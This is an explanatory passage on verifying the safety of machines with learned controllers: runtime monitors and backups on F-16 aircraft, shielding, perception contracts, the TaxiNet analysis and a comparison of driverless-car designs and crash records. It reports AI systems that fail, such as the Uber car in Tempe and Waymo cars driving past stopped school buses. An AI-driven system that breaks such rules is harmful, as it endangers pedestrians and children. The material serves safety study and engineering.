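The US Air Force has used a system of this kind for years, although this one supervises pilots rather than a network. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, which can save pilots who are disoriented or unconscious. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flights.

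According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These rescue counts don't show how often the system pulled up needlessly or failed to act.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It also acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, to avoid interfering with missions. A proof about the monitor and backup holds whether a pilot or a neural network is flying, but the service record with pilots may not apply to a network. Pilots rarely fly to the last safe moment by mistake, but a network trained for speed might fly there constantly. It would then need the backup far more often, and a rare flaw in the backup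 would matter more.

Learned controllers have flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, under similar supervision. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, they disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand control to a human safety pilot. This system dates from the late 1990s, and engineers left it unchanged when they installed AI in 2022. Edwards Air Force Base says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The AI went on to fight mock battles against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other.

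A practical advantage of modularity is that a team can keep replacing the unverified part as long as the protection around it stays the same. The tests do not show that the design would be safe without people, because the final backup was a pilot.

Sudden switching can be disruptive, so *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Guardrails, that blends the two sets of commands. Guardrails simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now. The aircraft is in a safe state if the simulated flight breaks no limit and ends in a condition the backup can maintain, such as level flight. The pilot or AI has full control when the aircraft is far from any limit. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the backup's share of the command rises smoothly from zero to 100%.

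Tests of Guardrails on the same aircraft covered 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and location, and every limit held. Fourteen tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in five, so the main support for Guardrails is its proof and the aircraft model the proof relies on.

### Blocking unsafe actions before they happen

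A Simplex monitor transfers control of the machine to the backup. Shielding can instead leave the network in control but remove its unsafe options. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action in each state. It then blocks every action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, and the network picks from the rest.

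One test involved an agent that could slip into lava. Shielded agents trained with a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and rarely touched the lava. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping in throughout training. The threshold affects how far from the lava shielded agents have to stay.

A drone's shield has to check further ahead, because an action can be harmless now and make a crash unavoidable a second later. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) describes a shield that allows an action only if it passes two checks. The drone must not touch an obstacle in any state it could reach within a set number of steps, and it must be able to recover from all of those states. The recovery check relies on the drone's current state being safe. That is reasonable if the shield has been running since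 launch, because it would have blocked any action that led to an unsafe state.

Not every shield comes with a proof. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, added one to a learned controller that flies a simulated drone through forests, and compared the results on 180 missions:

| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

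This is a large improvement, but the drone still crashed on more than a fifth of its missions. Lee's paper includes a proof that the drone can stop within the free space it has measured, but the proof doesn't apply to the simulated drone, which takes 0.24 seconds to start responding to a command and then responds gradually. In a trial of an earlier version, 10 of 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone. Most of the collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera, which has a field of view of only 73 degrees. The current version keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds.

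### When the danger has no definition

All these monitors need information about where the dangers are. If a neural network supplies it, the safety proof again depends on an unverified network, and nobody can define "there is a pedestrian" in terms of pixels, just as nobody can define "this is a dog" that way.

One solution is to look for something easier to define, such as solid objects of any kind. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that does this with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm. Its designers proved that the algorithm detects any object at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the equipment.

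Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The scanner is then certain to detect an object 0.6 metres tall from 50 metres away, just far enough for the car to stop from 20 m/s. It is certain to detect a 0.4-metre object only from 30 metres, so the car must slow to 15 m/s to be sure of stopping in time. The system doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian, but it can't distinguish a child from a cardboard box and can only respond to either by coming to a full stop.

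Bansal and colleagues reduce unnecessary stops in two ways. When the network proposes an unsafe action, their system sends it the constraint that the action broke and lets it propose another before the backup takes over. They also let the safety layer use lane markings detected by a network, which safety standards normally forbid. They argue that this is acceptable if neither the lane detector nor the network's obstacle detector uses the other's output. That condition prevents one network from passing its errors to the other, but both could still fail at the same time in low sun.

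### Contracts for perception

Another approach is to work out how accurate perception has to be. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a perception contract as a limit on perception errors that is tight enough to prove the whole system safe. For the car whose backup takes over at 55 metres, the contract would be that the reported gap is never more than 5 metres too large. This is an ordinary guarantee in the assume-guarantee sense, stated in metres rather than pixels.

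Even a precisely stated contract may not be provable for a network that reads camera images. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow et al., 2024) describes a network with 234,136 parameters, trained to find the centre of a Lego road. Several verification tools could not handle its layers. Another tool calculated that tiny changes to an image might move the network's horizontal estimate anywhere from pixel 9 to pixel 107, in an image 112 pixels wide. The true range may be much narrower, but even a tight result would have covered only small changes to that image.

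Engineers can instead use a probabilistic contract, such as "the error is below 5 metres in at least 99% of cases in daylight", and support it with measurements. Peper and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Measure how often perception gives each answer in each state, and calculate a range for the true rate. If it was right in 95 of 100 images, for example, the true rate probably lies between 89% and 98%.
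2. Use a verifier to find the lowest probability of safe behaviour that these ranges allow.
3. Collect data in the place where the system will operate, and calculate how likely it is that the rates there also fall within the ranges.

The result has two parts. For example, there might be a 95% chance that the new environment fits the model and, if it does, the system might behave safely at least 99% of the time. If fog makes the cameras less accurate, the first figure falls, and engineers can see that the second may no longer apply.

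### Dividing the problem by conditions

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides up the conditions a system meets as well as the system itself. The paper studies TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. Its heading estimates were correct for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

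They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 15 states, plus one for failure. They counted how often TaxiNet mistook each state for another, separately for bright and dark conditions. They then combined these rates with models of the steering and the aircraft's movement to produce a summary of 20 time steps for each condition. For every starting state, the summary contains the probability of failure and of each state where the aircraft might end up.

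Engineers can then chain summaries together. In a small example from the paper, a system in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, stays in state 1 with probability 0.6 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. The probability of failure over two periods, starting in state 1, is therefore

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

For TaxiNet, failure means being more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. These are the worst-case probabilities if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the central position, pointing roughly straight ahead:

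| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

Analyzing all the images together would have hidden that most of the danger comes from darkness. A model racing car's risk similarly depended on the direction of the turn, with a 33.8% chance of failure over four left turns and 6.9% over four right turns.

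The method saves time only on long or numerous sequences. Preparing both TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, after which checking any sequence took almost no time. Checking a sequence as a whole took 7 seconds when it had two bright periods but 482 seconds when it had 64.

Watson and colleagues also give an upper limit on the chance of failure for sequences whose order nobody knows in advance. If the chance of failure in each period is at most ε, the chance over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, as long as a condition on the aircraft's likely states holds again after each period. For TaxiNet in any mixture of light and dark, the smallest ε they proved was 0.306. After five periods the limit is 84%, which is correct but too high to be of much practical use.

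They advise treating the high failure rates with caution because the models are simplified. A more serious problem is that the analysis treats perception errors at successive steps as independent once the state and lighting are known. A shadow on the taxiway could cause the same error in many images in a row, and the aircraft could drift much further than the analysis predicts.

### Combining proofs with tests

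Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that uses proofs where it can and simulated tests elsewhere. In one example, a car has to brake automatically for the car in front. It has three distance sensors:

- a radar, accurate if the car in front is wide enough
- a laser, accurate if there is no rain or snow
- a camera with a neural network, which has no guarantee.

The car uses the median, or middle, of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both within a metre of the true distance, the median must be too, whatever the camera reports. In these conditions, which cover 35% of the simulated scenes, the readable part of the design makes a proof about the neural network unnecessary, so ScenicProver could spend all its testing time on the other 65%.

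In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind, using satellite positioning and a camera. These are the probabilities of safe behaviour that each approach could guarantee after eight hours of testing:

| System | Testing the whole system | Proofs and tests combined | Statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

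For the braking system, the combined approach produced a stronger guarantee in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. For the drone, it halved the upper bound on the probability of failure.

Part of this gain comes from extra assumptions. Vin and colleagues took the accuracy of the radar and laser from hypothetical guarantees from manufacturers, which the whole-system tests did not use. They also assumed that the brakes work as expected at least 99% of the time, and they left the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The comparison shows that guarantees about parts are useful when engineers have them, but it doesn't show where reliable guarantees would come from.

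A person spent significant time writing the proofs for the braking system example, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone example in a few minutes. The tool uses the contracts to generate the statements to be proved, and Lean checks each proof.

### Proving the whole loop

A more ambitious goal is to prove that a machine stays safe with a neural network in control and no backup. The verifier follows a set of possible states from step to step, as it does for decision trees, but it also has to bound the network's commands at each step. Any overestimate at one step enlarges the starting set for the next. If each step widened the set by an extra 10%, the set would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps.

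*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition on this task. In 2025, five tools attempted 12 problems, with slight improvements in speed since the year before. On two of the problems, controlling a single pendulum and controlling the orientation of a rotating body, one tool's results differed from the others' because it modelled the problem differently. A proof therefore has to come with the exact model it used.

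These are small machines, like the quadrotor in the network verification competition, whereas TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes images as input. For machines that rely on cameras, a verified backup or a measured model of perception is currently much more practical than a proof of the whole loop.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying the same pattern to AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three components:

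- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee could be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The braking car is a simple example. Its world model is the equations for speed and distance, its specification is that the car must not hit the obstacle, and its verifier is the calculation of the stopping distance.

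Of the tools described here, ScenicProver is the closest to a working version of the proposal. It has a program that generates scenes, contracts that define safe behaviour, and a combination of proofs and tests that yields a number. But it checks one machine in simulated conditions that its users chose, while the proposal is meant to cover AI systems whose actions could have much wider effects.

The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate model of the world. Under the proposal, however, the model needs to include only the effects that matter for the specification, and where possible it should allow for more than could really happen. This works for the car, because colour and music have no effect on stopping distance. It is much harder for an AI system that talks to millions of people. If the specification forbids serious harm, the relevant effects include what people believe after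 reading the system's answers and what they then do. A model that allows for every possible reaction would never let a verifier approve anything, which is the same difficulty that Seshia and colleagues saw in modelling traffic.

A verifier also can't establish that the world model is true. Suppose it proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a billion if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The overall guarantee is then only that the chance of harm is at most about 1%. Lowering that figure much would take better evidence for the model, because better proofs would barely change it. Peper and colleagues' third step provides such evidence for one narrow task, and a general version would need similar evidence for every part of the model.

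### Machines that use foundation models

Foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and many newer robots, make these questions more pressing. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that use these models. They want the foundation model to interpret images, suggest plans and draft specifications without directly controlling the machine, and they don't try to verify the model itself.

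In this design, the network turns what its sensors detect into a symbolic world model, an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships. Conventional software can then reason about the list, and engineers can write contracts for it that state the units, the expected accuracy and the conditions in which perception is reliable. When those conditions are not met, the component should report "unknown" instead of guessing. During operation, a Simplex monitor and a verified backup are the final safeguard.

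*GURU* (2026) applies a similar division of labour to engineering and operations work. Learned agents propose solutions, validated programs such as physics solvers act as the trusted alternative, and explicit rules determine which to use.

Zheng and colleagues concede that the link between physical observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments, and that better perception alone cannot remove the uncertainty. They also warn that any specification a foundation model writes needs independent checks, because an error in the model's understanding of the task could otherwise enter both the machine and its test.

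The runtime layer also needs an action that is known to be safe. A car can brake, and an aircraft can return to level flight. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but if someone asks how to help a person who has stopped breathing, refusing could be more dangerous than answering.

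## Modular and end-to-end designs in automated driving

Driverless cars are the largest practical test of these ideas. Developers have built them as chains of readable modules, as single trained networks and as mixtures of the two, often adding a runtime monitor. The cars have now driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, so we can examine crash records and accident investigations as well as design arguments.

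### From sensors to steering

The traditional design is a chain of four modules. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) note that engineers can debug, improve or replace one module at a time. However, the modules often contain neural networks, so a modular car can still have opaque parts.

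An end-to-end system learns the whole task, from sensor data to actions. In its purest form, it is a single network that doesn't have to produce a list of objects. Nebot and Berrio Perez favour this approach because nobody can write a rule for every rare situation on the road, and a network trained on enough driving can learn the internal representation that best suits the task.

Many developers now combine modular and end-to-end designs. They train several networks together and pass long lists of learned numbers, called embeddings, between them, but they also make the networks output descriptions of objects and road layouts that people can read.

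| Design | What passes between the parts | What engineers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Objects, predicted paths, a planned path | Each module against its own contract, though usually only by measurement for perception |
| Single network | Numbers with no agreed meaning | The behaviour of the whole car, and robustness to small changes in an image |
| Mixed | Embeddings as well as readable objects | The accuracy of the objects, and whether the planned path avoids them |

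The readable objects in a mixed design are of limited help in proving that the planner is safe. Suppose engineers want to prove that the planner never chooses a path within a metre of a listed object. In a modular car, they can consider every list the planner might receive. In the General Motors design described in *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), the part that generates the path receives embeddings along with the readable objects, so a proof would have to cover every value the embeddings could take. Checking each finished path against the list of objects while the car is driving, as a runtime monitor does, is much easier.

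Joint training can also change what an interface means. The supplier Bosch keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning, and its technology chief, Mathias Pillin, considers it an advantage that the interfaces between them adapt during training. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* reports that Pillin gave no clear answer when asked how interpretable those interfaces are. If the interfaces adapt, engineers can't assume that an interface contract they tested on one version still holds after retraining.

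### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a modular system, and it recorded what each stage concluded. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used those records to reconstruct the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
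|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane and nowhere, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

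The system predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As a result, it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history, and usually classed her as stationary. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip.

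The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. Within Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking, it needed about 42 metres to stop.

By the time the system identified the danger, it could no longer stop the car within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The design relied on the human operator to take over in an emergency but did not alert her when this delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

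The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

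Modularity helped the investigators identify the faulty step, and Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its type changes. Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding where something went wrong in an end-to-end system is "just short of impossible". That may overstate the difficulty for mixed designs, which can also record readable outputs, but a single network has no object type to record unless its designers add one.

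Dividing Uber's system into modules did not prevent the crash. The prediction module needed to know how an object had been moving, but the perception module supplied that information only while the object's type stayed the same. Anyone who had written down both conditions as contracts between the modules could have seen the mismatch. A simple test for it is to change a moving object's type and check that its predicted speed doesn't drop to zero. Modular design made that test possible, but someone still had to think of it. The NTSB attributed much of the risk to Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor supervision of operators and a lack of staff with a background in safety management.

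### How errors build up along the chain

Even without a fault like this one, small errors in one module can become large errors in the next. Suppose the perception module locates a pedestrian to within 0.1 metres, ten times a second. If the prediction module calculates her speed from two successive positions, the distance between them could be wrong by 0.2 metres over a tenth of a second. Her calculated speed could then be wrong by 2 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. Her predicted position three seconds ahead could be wrong by about 6 metres, or nearly two lanes.

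If prediction uses positions one second apart, the same 0.2-metre error changes the estimated speed by only 0.2 m/s. The predicted position is then wrong by at most about 0.7 metres, assuming she walks at a steady speed. Discarding the history in Tempe was so damaging because it removed the earlier positions that this calculation needs.

A chain of modules can also lose information about uncertainty. If the perception module gives a 55% probability that an object is a bicycle and 45% that it is a pedestrian, but passes on only the label "bicycle", the planner can't account for both possibilities.

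Joint training reduces these problems. When engineers train perception separately, they typically score it on average accuracy, so an error about a parked car behind counts as much as one about a child ahead. Joint training uses errors in the final path to adjust planning, prediction and perception together, so perception becomes most accurate where it affects the driving. Embeddings can also preserve uncertainty that a single label would discard. But training only makes large errors less common, and doesn't give a verifier an upper limit on them.

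The best-known research example is UniAD, a jointly trained chain of networks that track objects, map the road, predict movements and plan a path. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UniAD, compares it with a version in which the tasks shared image features but did not use each other's results. Connecting the tasks reduced the average collision rate of the planned paths from 0.94% to 0.43%, and their average distance from the human driver's path from 1.15 to 1.00 metres. Both versions were trained jointly, so the improvement comes from the connections between the tasks. This is evidence that some internal structure improves an end-to-end system's planning, apart from any benefit for verification.

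These tests used recordings, in which other road users can't react to the planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replaying recorded data insufficient for this reason. UniAD did much worse on Bench2Drive, a simulator with traffic that reacts, succeeding on only 16% of 220 short routes. The network in *DriveTransformer*, by Jia, You and colleagues (2025), succeeded on 35%. It drops the fixed order of the chain and lets all tasks exchange information at each layer, partly to stop errors from accumulating. It also represents the scene and stores information from earlier moments differently, so the higher score can't be attributed to dropping the fixed order alone.

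### What the companies say

Tesla has moved furthest from its earlier modular design. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the 2024 version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) replaced thousands of lines of handwritten rules with a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, as saying that the company originally used modules because they were much easier to debug, but found it very difficult to write human values as code. Teslarati reports that Tesla has built tools to make the network interpretable and testable, so the company has not given up on inspecting it.

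Wayve, a British company that supplies carmakers, also trains one model for the whole driving task. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that one large model spreads the cost of development over many kinds of car and adapts quickly to each. His argument has little bearing on verification.

Waymo combines modular and end-to-end design. It says that dozens of specialised modules become impossible to maintain, but that a single network is too hard to understand. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes networks that exchange embeddings and learn together, but also output objects and road layouts that the company uses to validate the car's decisions. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's onboard software, told Axios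 that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best models hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

Waymo's separate layer resembles a Simplex monitor but is harder to verify. Waymo says the layer enforces firm limits based on physics and traffic law, but also that it is based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. It may catch more mistakes than a simple monitor would, but engineers would have to verify its learned parts before they could rely on it to prove that the car is safe.

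General Motors makes the most explicit claims about verification. Agarwal, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, writes that engineers can test modules individually but that modular systems adapt poorly to new situations. He considers end-to-end systems hard to validate and thinks that adding safety rules around them only partly solves the problem. GM's answer is a jointly trained system with readable objects and limits on the planned path. This sounds reasonable, but the article has no test results showing that the design is easier to validate.

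Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, seems to have chosen a similar design. *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), a post on an investors' forum, quotes Mobileye's description of a "compound AI system" and says the company has kept its modular architecture but rewritten some modules as end-to-end networks.

### Waymo's record

Waymo offers the most detailed public safety evidence. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

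| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also increases the human injury rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the difference in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

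The mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation, but Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries.

Researchers outside the company found the same pattern in earlier data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents a study by a research institute that American insurers fund. The researchers used reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Deciding which crashes to count took a lot of judgement, since only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes reported by all companies met the standard.

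Waymo keeps updating its software, so neither comparison covers one fixed system. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end AI would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that the old safety data carries over would be suspect. The same doubt applies, to a lesser extent, to any large update.

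Waymo's cars have a good crash record but have repeatedly broken a simple traffic law. In 2025, its cars in Texas and Georgia stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software was designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so it could treat a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction and move it on.

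Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025 to stop its robotaxis from running school bus stop signs. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating the cars' behaviour around school buses, and that NHTSA is investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica.

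### Tesla's record

Most of Tesla's evidence concerns cars with a driver who must watch the road and be ready to take over. In February 2026 the company reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles of supervised FSD driving in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one every 5.3 million miles. Internet Info Agency (2026) gives Tesla's figures for comparison:

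| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with supervised FSD | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.18 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 0.86 million |
| US average | 0.66 million |

FSD looks eight times as safe as the US average, but only 2.4 times as safe as other Teslas with active safety features. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, which analyzes an earlier version of these statistics, Koopman points out that the US average Tesla uses represents cars more than 12 years old, and concludes that the company's claims don't stand up to scrutiny. Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes much of the age difference, but the result could still reflect drivers switching FSD on when the driving is easy.

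Tesla also reported in July 2026 that supervised FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five European countries (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla FSD Supervised is 5.2x safer than manual driving*).

Tesla has published much less about its driverless cars. It began commercial service in Austin in September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified that the car meets federal standards. Rallies' *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions* (2026) counts 14 crashes of Tesla's earlier robotaxis between mid-2025 and February 2026. Calculating a crash rate also requires the mileage, which companies don't have to disclose, so IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

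NHTSA has several other investigations of Tesla under way:

- One examines whether FSD detects when fog, dust or glare has blinded its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).
- Another concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that it covered 62 complaints by December 2025.
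- In October 2026, NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in school zones.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths in federal records where one of Tesla's systems was reportedly in use. The records are heavily redacted. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation of FSD in poor visibility were either completely blacked out or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Anyone can follow the fault in Tempe through the modules because investigators published what each one did, but a readable design is of little help to outsiders if the company keeps its records secret.

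### Why the crash rates don't compare the designs

It is tempting to treat these records as a contest between Waymo's mixed design and Tesla's single network. But the two companies differ in almost everything else that affects a crash rate:

| | Waymo | Tesla's supervised FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar, with detailed maps | Cameras |
| Where it drives | Chosen areas around five cities | Roads across the United States and Canada |
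| Human driver | None in the car | Must watch the road and intervene |
| What counts as a crash | Injuries and airbags, from federal reports | Major collisions, from Tesla's own data |
| Comparison | Human drivers on similar streets | Manually driven Teslas and the US average |

The presence of a human driver is enough to invalidate the comparison. If FSD steers towards a lorry and the driver turns away in time, no collision enters the statistics. Tesla's figure therefore measures the software and the driver together. Supervising the software can also make drivers less attentive, as it did in Tempe, so simply subtracting the driver's contribution would not give the software's own crash rate.

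Sensors could easily matter more than architecture. A camera-only modular system might fail in the same fog as a camera-only end-to-end one. A fair test would run both designs in identical cars, with the same sensors, training data, routes and supervision. None of the companies' figures come from such a test. The designs may also differ less than the debate suggests, since Waymo trains its networks jointly and Tesla builds tools to inspect its own.

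### What the companies have verified

None of these companies' accounts includes a formal proof that its car drives safely. Their evidence consists of simulations, road tests and crash statistics. The companies use readable outputs mainly to find faults and to check paths while the car is moving. These uses are valuable, but they provide much less assurance than proving each module correct and combining the proofs would.

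The school buses show that a safety record can fall far short of verification. "Do not pass a school bus while its red lights are flashing" is a precise rule, and engineers can state it formally if the car's software lists the bus and the state of its lights. If a conventional planner made the decision, a verifier could look for any situation in which the priority given to getting out of the way overrides the requirement to wait. For a learned planner, engineers could put the rule in the layer that checks each path and verify that part of the layer. Either proof would still depend on the car recognising the bus and its lights.

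Waymo's 271 million miles of driving can't replace such a check, because the company's injury statistics don't include cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street.

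## How randomised systems are verified

To fix a fault like the one in Tempe, an engineer usually starts by replaying the sensor records, which works only if the software behaves the same way again. A system that draws random numbers while it runs may not. Suppose that, in one particular scene, it chooses a dangerous action on one draw in 1,000. A tester who runs the scene once will almost certainly miss the failure, and an engineer who reruns the scene after a failure will almost certainly not reproduce it. By the 3/p rule, it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that scene is below one in 1,000.

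Two methods reduce this problem. Programs normally generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so anyone who records the seed can repeat the draws. A verifier can also treat the draw as another input. If a robot randomly passes an obstacle on the left or the right and both routes are safe, an ordinary proof covers both. Engineers need a probabilistic claim only when some draws are unsafe and they have to show that those draws are rare.

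### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

In practice, setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a language model give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model, given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

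The variation comes from rounding. As in the earlier example of 32-bit arithmetic, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same batch gives the same results every time, but users can't see or control what other people are asking, so the variation looks random to them.

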